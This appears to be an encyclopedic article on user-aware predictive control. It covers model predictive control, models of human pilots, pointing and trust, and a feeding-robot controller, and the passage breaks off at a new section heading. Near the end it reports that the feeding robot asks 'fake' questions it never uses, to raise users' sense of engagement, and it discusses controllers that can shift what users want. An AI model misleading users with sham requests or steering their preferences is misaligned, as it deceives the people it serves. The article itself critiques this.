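# User-aware predictive control and its effects on what users think and want

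## Control loops that contain a person

User-aware predictive control is a branch of automatic control in which a machine predicts how a person will respond to its actions and uses that prediction to decide what to do next. The machine may be a robot that brings parts to a worker, a program that sets exercise goals, or a recommender system that chooses which videos to show. Engineers began to measure people as parts of control systems during the Second World War, when they needed to know how gunners tracked a target. A user-aware controller goes further by planning with a model of the person while they use the machine. Such a controller can spare people effort, but it can also change their attention, their skill and perhaps what they want.

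A control loop is a cycle in which a controller measures a system, acts on it and measures again. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) describes an everyday example, a steering aid that shares the wheel with the driver to keep a car in its lane ("haptic" means through touch). The aid computes where the car will be in 0.7 seconds and applies a force to the steering wheel based on how far that point is from its planned path. The driver feels the force and can follow, ignore or resist it. The aid's force and the driver's together set the angle of the wheel, which steers the car, and the aid measures again.

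In control engineering, the *state* is the set of variables that describe the system at one moment, here the car's position in the lane, heading and speed. The *action* is whatever the controller sets, here the force on the wheel. *Feedback* is the measurement the controller receives after acting. The *objective* is the quantity the controller minimises or maximises, for instance the distance from the planned line plus a penalty on the force used. A *constraint* is a limit that no plan may exceed. For Abbink and colleagues, the important limit is the driver's strength, because the driver can overrule the aid as long as its force stays below that limit.

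How hard the aid should push is a compromise. Abbink and colleagues report a simulator experiment in which a guiding wheel improved lane following by at least 30 per cent and cut the need to look at the road by about 29 per cent. But when the experimenters put obstacles in the lane, the aid still steered for the middle, and drivers with it worked harder and hit more obstacles than drivers without it.

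### Model predictive control

The lane-keeping aid reacts to one predicted error. Model predictive control, or MPC, simulates several steps ahead, picks the best sequence of actions, applies only the first, then plans again. Controlling a water tank is a simple example.

The tank is 13 litres short of its target, and in the controller's model each litre pumped in closes the gap by one litre. The prediction horizon, the number of future steps the plan covers, is three. The objective is to minimise the sum of the squares of the remaining gaps and the amounts pumped over those steps. Pumping all 13 litres at once gives a total of 169. The best plan pumps 8, then 3, then 1, which leaves gaps of 5, 2 and 1 and gives a total of 104. A *myopic* controller, with a horizon of one step, would pump 6.5 litres because it would count only the first remaining gap. The plan must also satisfy any constraints.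 If the pump can deliver no more than 6 litres per step, the best plan becomes 6, 4.2 and 1.4.

The controller now pumps the first 8 litres and discards the rest of the plan. Suppose the tank leaks 1.5 litres per step and the model doesn't include the leak. The table shows three cycles in litres, with the last row rounded.

| Cycle | Gap measured | Best three-step plan | Pumped | Gap predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
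| 1 | 13 | 8, 3, 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 4, 1.5, 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5, 0.9, 0.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Each plan covers the next three steps, so the end of the plan moves forward as time passes. Engineers call this a receding horizon. Replanning corrects for much of the leak, but the measured gap still settles at about 2.4 litres because every new plan again assumes the tank doesn't leak. If the designer includes the leak in the model, the gap settles at about 0.2 litres.

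Real controllers do the same with more variables and less time. *Exploring Model Predictive Control to Generate Optimal Control Policies* (Jorgensen, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes the general form as a rule that gives the next state from the present state and action, a weighted sum of squared distances from the desired values over the horizon, and a list of inequalities that the plan must satisfy. The racing simulator steering system in *Cyber Racing Coach* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) plans four seconds ahead and replans ten times a second.

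### Four ways to treat the person

When a control loop includes a driver, the designer has to decide how much of the driver to model. The simplest choice is to treat the driver as a source of commands. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes input-mixing systems, in which the automation receives the driver's input and adds its own signal if necessary. Such a controller can smooth a jerky command or correct a dangerous one, but it cannot anticipate the next command, and its model does not include any effect of its last correction on that command. Abbink and colleagues also see a problem for the human. In a cockpit system where the autopilot flies while the stick is centred and the pilot's movements add to the autopilot's, they expect pilots to find it hard to tell when and how to disagree with the autopilot, and to lose some of their sense of how the aircraft itself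 responds. Nobody had studied the long-term effects at the time.

A second option, used in the racing system of Shen and colleagues, treats the user as a disturbance, like the leak. An earlier version of the system's planner treated the edge of the track as a hard limit. A human driver can push the car over that edge and leave the planner with no permissible plan, so the team replaced the limit with a steep penalty. They also capped the speed at 27.5 metres per second, because without a cap even small differences between the driver's steering and the planner's caused significant failures. The resulting controller can recover from almost anything the driver does, but it cannot prepare for what the driver is about to do or distinguish a deliberate wide line into a bend from a slip of the hand.

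In the third treatment, the person is part of the state. The controller's model then includes a user model, which predicts how the person's condition and behaviour respond to the controller's actions, and the controller counts as user-aware. One of the robots that Jorgensen and colleagues simulated brings work to a person at a desk. Each delivery raises a variable called workload, which falls at a fixed rate, and the objective is full productivity with workload near 25 per cent. The robot can therefore hold back a delivery before the person has too much to do, which neither of the simpler treatments allows.

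A controller of this kind works only as well as its variable describes the person. Jorgensen and colleagues programmed a humanoid robot to manage its eye contact with a speaker, using two modelled quantities, "connection" and "awkwardness". The robot planned its gaze as if the speaker's gaze would stay the same over the whole horizon, an assumption the team called probably false more often than not. In a test with 48 participants, the robot made 25 per cent more eye contact when its objective was connection than when it was awkwardness, but the participants' own ratings of connection did not differ statistically.

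The fourth treatment also includes the expectations people form about machines. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) describes user and computer as each other's environment. It uses active inference, a theory in which an agent predicts what it will sense and acts to avoid unwelcome surprises. To choose an action, the user has to predict the computer's response, which depends on the computer's model of the user. That model may in turn include the user's model of the computer.

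The difference from the third treatment matters when the machine changes. A driver who has learned that the aid always catches a drift towards the verge may stop watching for it. A model fitted to past behaviour can predict this inattention, but one that includes the driver's belief about the aid can also predict that the driver will keep relying on it, at least for a while, after an update makes it weaker. Including beliefs creates a regress of models within models, which the designer must cut off somewhere, and no sensor measures those beliefs directly. Murray-Smith and colleagues present only theory, with no implementation or results, so the practical benefit is still unknown.

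### Why the pair needs joint analysis

Measuring the driver once and the car once, then combining the two measurements, does not work, and research on pilots shows why. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) describes a simple tracking task. An operator sees only an error on a screen and moves a stiff stick to keep it at zero, while the target wanders unpredictably. The experimenters then change how the simulated vehicle responds to the stick.

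When the stick set the vehicle's position directly, the operator's output followed the accumulated error, so the operator worked as an integrator. When the stick set a rate of movement, the output was simply the error multiplied by a constant, about 0.14 seconds late. When the stick set an acceleration, the operator responded to how fast the error was changing, with a delay of about 0.43 seconds. The same task had produced three different "laws" of human control. The product of operator and vehicle, however, kept almost the same form:

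Y_p(jω) · Y_c(jω) ≈ ω_c · e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

Y_p is the pilot's response at frequency ω, Y_c is the vehicle's, and j is the imaginary unit. Dividing by jω represents integration, and the exponential represents a delay of τ seconds. The crossover frequency, ω_c, is where the combined gain falls to one. The pilot and vehicle together follow slower movements of the target closely, but feedback does little to help them follow faster ones. McRuer and Krendel call this the crossover model.

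Earlier British researchers had thought a mathematical treatment almost impossible, because a pilot would change methods, perhaps without noticing, on moving to another aircraft. In the crossover model, these changes follow a regular pattern, because the pilot adapts in whatever way keeps the combined system of pilot and aircraft well behaved. This demonstration relies on few recordings. One highly trained instructor pilot supplied all but the position-control case, which came from a relatively untrained non-pilot, and the delays were estimated by eye. The model also describes practised operators who give one task their full attention. According to McRuer and Krendel, adapting adds to the pilot's workload, takes concentration and leaves less capacity for the unexpected.

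At low to moderate speeds, steering a car's heading resembles the rate-control case. A steering aid that adds its own forces changes the response the driver feels, and the driver will probably adjust, so a user model fitted while the aid was off may be wrong as soon as it is switched on.

Computer interfaces show the same dependence. In *A Model-Based Approach to Analysis and Calibration of Sensor-Based Human Interaction Loops*, Eslambolchilar and Murray-Smith studied a handheld computer that users tilt to scroll a document and adjust the zoom. All four settings they tried were stable in simulation without a user. They then added a standard model of human control, with a reaction delay of 0.2 seconds, and calculated the phase margin, an angle that measures how much further delay a loop can take before it begins to oscillate. The phase margins ranged from 8 to 65.5 degrees. At 8 degrees both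 users complained about the control, and one said it was almost impossible to land on a picture. At 65.5 degrees the users made about a third as many corrections. Only two people tried each setting, so the results illustrate the effect more than they measure it. The phase margins matched the users' results for the best and worst settings but not for the order of the middle two, as users made somewhat more corrections at 25 degrees than at 16.

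Murray-Smith's *Stratified, computational interaction via machine learning* extends the idea to human–computer interaction in general. He argues that researchers should measure how well the user and machine perform together, rather than count the bits in the messages that pass between them, as is often done. His reasons are that even the simplest message requires a bodily movement, which the user guides by feedback, and that people usually send messages to a computer in order to control something. In his account, users can also choose how much of the loop to delegate. For example, he describes a music player with a plain wooden face, where the user picks a genre with a finger in a groove, and a full touch screen on the back for more precise choices.

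However, when a user delegates the choice of music with a casual gesture and gets a good playlist, the machine has supplied information that the user did not. Murray-Smith asks where this information comes from. The possible sources he lists include the user's past behaviour, the behaviour of similar users and the company's business priorities. He also remarks that someone who turns up the volume is probably controlling the happiness of the people in the room, and only incidentally the loudness. On that view, the control loop includes the listeners as well as the loudspeaker.

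### What an action can change in a person

A machine's action can change a person's present state, such as workload or attention. These changes happen within seconds or minutes and fade when the cause stops, as workload does in Jorgensen's model.

Abilities last longer, and they can change differently from performance in the moment. Shen and colleagues divided 48 people into three groups for 25 training runs. By the end, the group with full steering assistance scored about 95 out of 100, and the group that practised alone scored about 70. After a ten-minute break, everyone drove unaided. The assisted group now averaged 63 and the solo group 68, a difference too small to be statistically reliable, while a group whose assistance had gradually faded averaged 87. Full assistance improved driving during training but didn't leave people with more skill than practice alone. A ten-minute break is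 a short test of whether skills last, but testing everyone unaided is enough to separate their skill from the effect of the assistance.

A preference shift is a change over time in how a person values the same options. A driver who brakes later after a month with the aid may have learned to do so safely, which is a change in ability, or may have come to like driving that way, which is a change in preference. The braking record alone is not enough to tell which.

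The measurements a steering aid usually takes cannot show why conflict between the driver and the aid has decreased. Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues name conflicts between the driver's force and the controller's as one reason drivers reject these systems, so designers have good cause to want fewer of them. Abbink and colleagues suggest aids that learn each driver's preferences. The opposing forces on the wheel shrink when the aid learns the driver's line through a bend, but they also shrink when the driver comes to want the aid's line or merely stops resisting. A controller whose objective includes only force and lane position will score all three outcomes as success.

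## Models of how a user responds

A designer needs a user model to distinguish between a driver who has learned and one who has only stopped resisting. The model consists of the variables that make up the user state, a rule for how they change after each action, and a link between them and quantities a sensor can measure. Some user models describe an arm's movement over a fraction of a second, and others a person's trust over weeks.

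### Movement as optimal control

Optimal feedback control is a theory of how people move. It treats a person as a controller that minimises a quantity such as effort plus the distance by which a movement misses its target. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025), a review of such models, divides control into estimating the body's state from the senses and choosing muscle commands from that estimate. *Optimal Feedback Control for Modeling Human-Computer Interaction* (Fischer, Fleig and colleagues, 2021) applies the theory to people moving a mouse pointer along a line to a target.

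Their state has five variables: the pointer's position and velocity, the force on it, the excitation of the muscle and the position of the target. At each time step the state changes by the rule

x_next = A·x + (1 + σ·η)·B·u

where x is the state, u is the muscle command, and A and B are fixed matrices that describe the arm and the mouse together. The random number η changes at every step. Because the noise multiplies the command, strong commands are less precise than weak ones, which gives people a reason to slow down for small targets.

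The user cannot observe the whole state and has to estimate it:

x̂_next = A·x̂ + B·u + K·(y − H·x̂)

Here x̂ is the estimate, y is the sensory observation and H·x̂ is the observation the user expected. The gain K sets how much the difference between the two observations changes the estimate. If a user expects the pointer at 50 pixels, sees it at 60 and has a gain of 0.3, the estimate moves to 53. The muscle command is then u = −L·x̂, with L chosen to minimise the expected cost. That cost is the sum of the squared distance, velocity and force at the end of the movement, plus the effort during it. Engineers call this combination of linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise an LQG model.

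Fitting the model requires recordings of many repeated movements. Fischer and colleagues fitted its five free parameters separately for each participant, target and direction. The fitted model matched the recorded paths better than a model of the smoothest possible movement or a simple spring and damper, and it reproduced much of the variation between attempts. But because they fitted each target separately, the results don't show how well the model would predict the same person's movement to a new target.

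The model also has flaws that matter for a controller planning around the user. The designer must fix the duration of the movement in advance, so the model cannot predict when the user will reach the target. It smooths over the small corrections people make near the target. The fitted noise is also implausibly large, with a typical random deviation of 252 per cent of the intended command at each step, when earlier experiments suggest 10 to 25 per cent. Fischer and colleagues suspect that differences in timing between attempts account for part of the excess. If so, a controller that planned with the fitted value would treat a late start as unsteady movement.

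### Identifying control behaviour from data

Very different control strategies can produce similar movements, so a model's close match to a person's path is weak evidence that it has identified their strategy. In *The Impact of Reference-Command Preview on Human-in-the-Loop Control Behavior*, Rabiee, Mousavi and colleagues (2023) estimated the strategy from the data without first assuming what people were trying to minimise.

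In their experiment, 44 people turned a small steering wheel to keep a circle on a moving line on a screen. The circle responded to the wheel with a lag, which nobody explained to the participants. The line's path combined 30 waves whose timing changed at random in every trial, so participants could not learn to predict it through practice. Each person completed 40 one-minute trials within a week. One group of 11 saw only the line's current position, and three other groups of 11 also saw its path for the next 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds.

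The team described each person's behaviour in each trial as the sum of two responses:

wheel position = feedback response to the error + feedforward response to the line

Feedback corrects an error that has already appeared on the screen, while feedforward uses only the line's path and can act before an error appears. The team measured how the circle followed the line at 30 frequencies, then searched for the two responses, each with its own delay, that best reproduced those measurements.

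| Preview | Mean error, last five trials | Feedforward delay, last five trials | Feedback delay, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 253 ms | 288 ms |
| 0.5 s | 0.54 | 209 ms | 294 ms |
| 1 s | 0.44 | 23 ms | 266 ms |
| 1.5 s | 0.46 | 63 ms | 275 ms |

The errors are measured in marks on the screen, each 5.45 centimetres wide. Someone who never touched the wheel would have had an error of at least 0.96, so people without preview did barely better than that. Preview roughly halved the error. People used the visible path to start turning earlier, but they did not react to errors any faster, since the feedback delay hardly changed. With practice, they also learned to approximate the inverse of the system's dynamics, turning the wheel in advance by about the amount that would put the circle on the line. The group without preview did not learn this.

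One second of preview gave the lowest error, but the difference from 1.5 seconds was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether people can have too much preview. The team discarded 186 of the 1,760 trials because the circle left the screen. Only four of those were in the last five trials, so discarding them has little effect on the errors in the table.

The user model therefore depends on the display. A controller fitted to people who had no preview would predict that users follow the line about a quarter of a second late, and this prediction would be wrong once a designer added one second of preview to the screen.

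### Driver models inside steering controllers

A model of steering has to include preview, because a driver on an open road can see the bend ahead. It must also include the driver's arms, because when a steering aid turns the wheel, the driver's muscles stretch and resist by reflex before the driver decides how to respond. A driver who tenses opposing muscles also makes the wheel harder to move.

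*MPC-based Haptic Shared Steering System* (Rios Lazcano, Niu and colleagues, 2021) describes a model predictive controller whose prediction model combines the car and steering system with a model of the driver. The driver is modeled as an LQG controller that looks ahead, with sensory organs and with muscles that have reflexes and co-activation (the tensing of opposing muscles). The predictive controller calculates the assisting torque online from this model. A separate algorithm changes the weights in the objective as the car moves, which shifts authority between the driver and the aid.

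The team tested two versions of the controller's objective against a commercial lane-keeping system, with 19 participants in a fixed-base simulator at Toyota Motor Europe. The new controller reduced conflict between driver and car, in both measurements and drivers' ratings, while keeping the car closer to its path. These results support the design as a whole, but a comparison with a commercial system cannot show how much of the gain came from the driver model and how much from other differences between the controllers.

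The same approach works for robots that share a load with a person. Sharif Razavian (2025), in *Human-Aware Control for Physically Interacting Robots*, ran a model of human muscles and movement decisions inside the controller of a two-link robot arm. The controller could then set motor torques to reduce the user's predicted muscular effort. He demonstrated this only in simulation. The benefit to a real user would depend on how closely the model matches that person's muscles, and many quantities in detailed body models vary between people and with fatigue.

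### Inferring trust and workload

No sensor measures trust. A controller can only estimate it from what the user does, and Bayes' rule gives the method.

Suppose a system starts with a probability of 0.5 that its user trusts it. A trusting user follows its advice 90 per cent of the time and a distrusting user 40 per cent. The user accepts one recommendation. The probability of trust is now

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.45 / 0.65 ≈ 0.69

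A second acceptance would raise the probability that the user is trusting to about 0.84. Rejecting the second recommendation would instead lower it to about 0.27, because a trusting user rarely rejects a recommendation.

Trust can also change between observations, so a full model needs a transition rule that gives the probability of moving from one state to another after each action. Suppose the system makes a visible mistake after the first acceptance, and such a mistake makes one in five trusting users distrustful. The estimated probability of trust drops from 0.69 to 0.55 before the user responds again, and another acceptance raises it to 0.74. To set the transition probabilities, the designer needs repeated observations of people before and after mistakes, preferably with an independent measure of trust, such as a questionnaire.

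The calculation fails when the model leaves out another reason for the same behaviour. Suppose a third kind of user presses "accept" from habit, also 90 per cent of the time. Trusting and habitual users are then equally likely to accept, so an acceptance cannot distinguish them. Trust starts with a probability of 0.5, as before, and habit and distrust with 0.25 each. Ten acceptances in a row almost rule out distrust but raise the probability of trust to only 0.67, compared with 0.9997 in the two-state model. Trust remains twice as likely as habit, however many acceptances follow.

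To tell the two explanations apart, the designer needs an observation for which they predict different behaviour, rather than more data of the same kind. For example, the designer could check whether the user still accepts recommendations after seeing the system make an obvious mistake, or measure how long the user looks at a recommendation before accepting it.

Workload models work the same way but use different evidence. The update rule may be as simple as the desk-delivery robot's. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) suggest measuring gaze direction and facial expression as signs of mental workload or attention. ("HCPS" stands for human-centred cyber-physical systems, such as cars with driver assistance.) Gaze has a problem similar to the habit problem, since a driver who stares at the road may be concentrating or daydreaming.

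An assistant can also infer a user's lasting limitations. In a simulated navigation task, the assistant in *More Than Irrational* (2025) watched a user's moves and estimated how fast the user forgot things. It was rewarded when the user found the goal and penalized for each intervention. It learned to leave users with good memories mostly alone and to adapt the type and timing of its help for the others. All the users were simulated, and real people may wander for reasons other than forgetting.

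### Models of choice and models learned from logs

The trust example took the figures of 90 and 40 per cent as given. In practice, they have to come from a model of how people choose. A common one in robotics is the noisily rational model:

P(a) = exp(θ·R(a)) / Σ exp(θ·R(b))

R(a) is the expected reward of option a, and the sum runs over all the options b. When θ is zero, the person chooses at random, and as θ grows, the person picks the best option more reliably. Using the model requires only a record of choices and an estimate of each option's worth.

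In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues found a simple case in which no value of θ fits people's choices. Participants stacked cups with a robot. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain, while an unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80 per cent of the time, for an average of 21. Under the formula, a person would choose the unstable tower at least half the time, whatever θ is, but most people built the stable one.

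The team's alternative, taken from cumulative prospect theory in behavioural economics, adjusts the rewards and probabilities before comparing them. A gain of R is valued at R to the power α, with α between zero and one. If α is 0.8 and the probabilities are unchanged, the stable tower is worth 11.0 and the unstable one 8.3, so the preference reverses. In the theory, losses can also weigh more than gains, and people can overestimate small risks.

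In a second study, people imagined approaching a yellow light in a rental car that they had to return on time. Most chose to stop even when the light had only a 5 per cent chance of turning red and accelerating was the better choice. The risk-aware model predicted these choices better than the other model did, but the two were about equally accurate when the chance was 95 per cent and stopping was the better choice. A model with more parameters can more easily fit any set of choices, so the more convincing evidence is that people worked more efficiently with a robot that planned with the risk-aware model, and preferred it. Kwon and colleagues suggest using such a model mainly where the options have similar expected rewards. When the rewards were far apart, participants chose the better option in 93 per cent of trials.

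A designer can also learn the response directly from interaction logs, without relying on a theory. In the simplest version, the state is a summary of recent events and the update rule is a table of how often each response followed each action. The table contains no data on actions that the controller that produced the logs never took. If that controller gave advice only when it was almost certainly right, the logs will show very trusting users, but not how they respond to bad advice.

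Hajnorouzi and colleagues worry that passively recorded data may never include rare actions that matter for safety. Their program therefore uses a simulated driver built in ACT-R, a computer model of human perception, memory and decisions that runs in steps of about 50 milliseconds. The program feeds the simulated driver a sequence of events, records its responses and builds a small machine with a finite number of states that responds in the same way. It then runs random test sequences to find disagreements between the machine and the simulated driver, and feeds each disagreement back into the learning process.

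The program then searches for a control strategy that stays safe against everything the learned driver can do. This guarantee covers only the learned driver, so Hajnorouzi and colleagues also test the strategy in the full simulation and refine the model if the strategy fails. They cannot prove that this refinement will ever finish. A real driver would be much harder to test, because nobody can reset a person to the same state before each new sequence.

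### Active inference

Optimal control separates the cost from the estimate. Active inference puts both into one quantity, the expected free energy of an action:

G = −(expected information gain) − (expected log-probability of what the agent will observe, under its preferences)

The agent picks the action with the lowest G. Its goal is a probability distribution over observations, called a preference prior, which assigns high probability to observations the agent strongly prefers. The information term rewards actions that reduce uncertainty, such as asking what the user wants.

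Murray-Smith and colleagues set out five ways to use such agents in a loop with a person.

| Configuration | What the designer models or builds as an active inference agent | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The user | Simulate users or interpret recorded behaviour |
| Mutual interaction | The user and the system | Simulate how each adapts to the other |
| Construction | The system, with the user as part of its environment | Run with a real user |
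| Transduction | An interface between the user and an existing system | Run with a real user |
| Reflection | The system, with an active inference model of the user inside it | Plan with predictions of the user's response |

That 2024 paper was theory only, but researchers have since built some of these configurations. *An Active Inference Model of Mouse Point-and-Click Behaviour* (Klar, Stein and colleagues, 2025) simulates a user who moves a cursor along a line and clicks on a target. The state contains the cursor's position and velocity and the last two positions of the mouse button. The simulated user perceives everything 100 milliseconds late, so it estimates the past state and predicts the current one from that estimate and its own recent actions.

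The agent's preference distribution favors observations of the cursor at the target, a successful click and, with a much narrower tolerance, no misclick. Under that distribution, a misclick counts a hundred times as heavily as a time step without a successful click. The agent therefore waits to click until it is fairly sure the cursor is on the target. Its movement times rose with difficulty at the same rate as those of the human user the team compared it with, but its fixed delay was shorter.

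The simulation used the same parameters for every target. *Thermodynamic Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) describes this as an advantage over other optimal control models, which usually need retuning for each target or user. However, Klar and colleagues adjusted the parameters by hand to match one person. They also left out information gain because it took too long to compute, so the simulation tests only half of the formula for G.

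*Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm* (2026), an example of transduction, has a mediating program control the arm instead of the user. The program asks the questions with the highest expected information gain about the user's preferences, then controls the arm based on what it has inferred. The user was again simulated, which leaves out people who answer inconsistently or change their minds. *Active Inference with People* (2026) uses the method to adapt experiments with people as they run, in one case for testing and in another for assigning treatments.

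### When each side models the other

In the reflective configuration, the machine and the user predict each other. Murray-Smith and colleagues write the basic case as U (S (U′)), a user U with a system S that contains a model U′ of the user. If the modelled user also has a model of the system, the machine's side becomes S (U′ (S″)), and further levels can be added in the same way.

One scale ranks agents by how they model their partners. A level 1 agent behaves the same regardless of its partner's internal state. A level 2 agent adapts to what it believes about a level 1 partner, and a level 3 agent also considers how its partner models it. A level 4 machine can choose actions that make its beliefs clear to the user, and a level 5 user can work out the intention behind those actions.

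Working models include only part of how a user and a machine predict each other. The robot that managed its eye contact planned as if the speaker's gaze would not change. Fischer and colleagues give the user a model of the computer but assume that this model is exact, so the user can never be wrong about the computer. In Klar and colleagues' simulation, the user is slightly uncertain about how the mouse behaves, but the mouse has no model of the user.

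An invented example shows the problem with each shortcut. A bend requires 10 newtons of force at the steering wheel. The aid has been supplying 6 and the driver 4. An update then reduces the aid's share to 3 newtons, and the car sets its speed for the bend based on the total force it predicts.

Suppose the driver still expects 6 newtons from the aid at first and corrects half of the remaining error after each bend. The driver supplies 4 newtons on the first bend, 5.5 on the second and 6.25 on the third, so the total rises from 7 to 8.5 to 9.25. A user model with a fixed response predicts 4 newtons every time. This is correct for the first bend, but the car will keep slowing down for bends long after the driver has adapted. A model that assumes the driver knows the aid exactly predicts 7 newtons immediately, so the car takes the first bend too fast. Only a model that includes the driver's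 mistaken expectation predicts the driver's force correctly on every bend, and to build it the designer has to estimate both the expectation and how quickly it changes.

That model also cannot account for a driver who notices that the aid adapts and deliberately pushes less so that the aid will do more. It would represent the reduced effort as slow learning. Predicting this behavior would require the driver's model of the aid to include the aid's model of the driver, which adds quantities to infer and computation at every step.

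Before the update, all three models predict the same 4 newtons. They would fit a log of any length equally well if the aid never changed during the recording, so the designer can choose between them only by changing the aid and watching how the driver responds.

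## How a user-aware predictive controller is designed

A user model predicts how a person will respond, but the designer still has to decide how the controller uses that prediction by choosing a target, limiting the burden on the user and setting how far ahead the controller plans. *Beyond Failure Recovery* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete design of this kind for a robot that picks up food for people with limited mobility.

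### A feeding robot that manages engagement

The robot arm lifts food from a plate by skewering, scooping or twirling it. An image-based model estimates where the fork should go, and most of the robot's uncertainty comes from this estimate. Earlier robots usually asked the user for help only when they were unsure or had failed. Fang and colleagues argue that this leaves the user passive for long stretches of a meal, but that asking too often tires the user. Their controller, Engagement-aware MPC (E-MPC), decides before each attempt whether to ask a question and which one to ask.

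The robot can ask two kinds of question. For a hard question, it shows the user a picture of the food and asks them to draw where the fork should go, which helps the robot pick up the food. For an easy question, it asks the user to choose the shape of the food from a list, but it does not use the answer. The easy questions, which the team calls "fake" queries, serve only to keep the user engaged.

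The user state has two variables, engagement and workload, each between 0 and 1. Engagement stands for how actively the user takes part in decisions, and it follows the rule

g_t = e^(−λδ) · g_k + (1 − e^(−λδ)) · k(q)

Here g_t is the predicted engagement, g_k is the engagement when the robot last asked something, δ is the number of seconds since then and λ is a decay rate. The impact of the question, k(q), is zero if the robot stays silent. The rule is a weighted average of the old engagement and the new question's impact, with less weight on the old engagement as time passes. If the robot asked the same question at every step, engagement would settle at that question's impact. In the team's simulations, the easy question has an impact of 0.5 and the hard one an impact of 1, so easy questions alone cannot keep engagement above 0.5 for long.

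The workload model comes from earlier research on feeding robots:

w_t = γ · w_init + (a_0 · q_t + a_1 · q_(t−1) + …) + w_0

The first term is the user's initial workload multiplied by a weight γ, and w_0 is a constant. Each q contains two scores, one for the difficulty of the question and one for the difficulty of answering it. Both scores are 1 for the easy question and 2 for the hard one. The weights a_0, a_1 and so on set how much a question adds to workload now and at later steps. The formula includes nothing else about the meal, so the estimate does not rise when the user is tired for another reason.

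E-MPC then looks for the sequence of questions and silences that minimises the sum, over the horizon, of

(g_des − g)² + λ_w · max(0, w − τ_w)²

The first part is the squared distance from the engagement the user wants, g_des. The second part is a penalty that is zero while workload is at or below the limit τ_w. The controller can let workload exceed the limit, but the penalty then grows quickly because λ_w is large.

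One rule is absolute. If the robot has low confidence in its next attempt and has already used its two retries on the same piece of food, it must ask the hard question. Otherwise, it may ask either question or stay silent. If the workload limit had also been absolute, the two rules could have left the controller with no permissible plan, which is the problem Shen and colleagues had at the edge of their race track.

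Before the meal, each user answers four questions with a slider. In the first two, users rate how engaged they would feel if they kept answering drawing questions or shape questions, and these ratings set the impacts. The third answer sets the engagement target, and the fourth sets the workload limit. On the workload scale, 10 per cent means about one drawing question in five minutes, and 100 per cent means about ten. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that answers about imagined situations can be noisy.

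Users can also change the target during the meal. One participant started at 0.8 and lowered it twice, and the robot switched from asking drawing questions to asking shape questions, then went silent. But the target stays fixed within each plan, so the controller never predicts that its questions might change how engaged the user wants to be.

### One planning step

In an illustrative example of how the controller chooses, a user has an engagement of 0.8 and wants to stay there. Given the time since the last question, the old engagement has a weight of 0.607 and a new question has a weight of 0.393. The workload limit is 0.5 and the penalty weight is 10. A hard question would raise workload to 0.6, while the other two options would keep it below the limit. The table covers only one step ahead and uses unrounded weights.

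| Option | Predicted engagement | Cost of missing the target | Workload penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question | 0.879 | 0.006 | 0.100 | 0.106 |
| Easy question | 0.682 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Silence | 0.485 | 0.099 | 0 | 0.099 |

The controller chooses the easy question, even though its answer doesn't help the robot. The hard question would keep engagement closer to the target, but its workload penalty outweighs this advantage. Any penalty weight above about 0.8 gives the same result. If the robot had been unsure and out of retries, the help rule would have removed the other two options, and the controller would have asked the hard question, with an objective value of 0.106.

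### Results from simulations and ten users

Fang and colleagues first tested E-MPC on simulated users with engagement targets of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Each run lasted ten steps, with a horizon of five. They scored satisfaction at each step as one minus the distance between engagement and its target, or as zero if workload exceeded the limit or the robot failed to pick up the food.

With an engagement target of 0.8 and a workload limit of 0.5, E-MPC scored 0.73. Without the workload penalty, engagement came closer to the target, but workload exceeded the limit in half of the steps and the score fell to 0.38. Without the engagement term, the score fell to 0.31. Removing either term mattered much less for users who wanted little involvement. With a target of 0.2, removing the workload penalty left the score at 0.93, and removing the engagement term lowered it to 0.88.

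Banning the easy questions lowered satisfaction for all three kinds of user. E-MPC also did better than a robot that asked at random and one that asked at regular intervals. The engagement in these scores is calculated with the same equation the controller uses to plan. As the team points out, the scores therefore measure how well the controller optimises, not whether the equation describes people.

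The team then tested a real robot arm with ten people aged 19 to 29. None had a mobility limitation, but they wore resistance bands to imitate one. Each person used E-MPC and an earlier controller that prompted the user for help when its uncertainty was high relative to the user's workload. In each session the robot tried to pick up ten pieces of food. Participants rated both controllers from 1 to 5.

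| Rating | Earlier controller | E-MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Kept them at the engagement they wanted | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Interaction with the robot | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Sense of control | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Success at the task | 4.7 | 4.5 |

The first three differences were statistically significant and the last was not. Nine of the ten participants preferred E-MPC, and all ten found the workload acceptable with both controllers. During the study, 51.65 per cent of the robot's questions did not help with the task.

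The results suggest that people like a robot that involves them more, but they are weaker evidence that the planning itself helped, because the earlier controller had no engagement target and no easy questions. The real users never tried a robot that simply asked a question every minute or so, which might have pleased them as much. People who depend on a feeding robot at every meal may also react differently from healthy young adults during one session. Fang and colleagues list the lack of participants with mobility limitations as a limitation and expect that such users may want different levels of engagement and tolerate different workloads.

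The team also used the direction of participants' heads to estimate where they were looking. When modelled engagement was more than 0.3 away from the target, participants looked at the food plate 4 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent otherwise. They looked at none of the relevant objects 18.2 per cent of the time, compared with 14.8 per cent otherwise. (The study's text reports this as an increase of 123 per cent, but the figures in its table give about 23 per cent.) These differences are not an independent check of the engagement model, because modelled engagement depends on when the robot last asked something, and people naturally look less at the tablet and its pictures of food when there is no question to answer.

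The participants' increased sense of control is harder to interpret because more than half of the questions had no effect on what the robot did. Fang and colleagues raise the concern that users may take such questions for real requests, which could amount to deception. They suggest that future robots instead engage people in ways that are openly explained. Whether the questions are manipulative depends on what makes an influence acceptable, which cannot be determined from the design alone.

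### Daily walking goals

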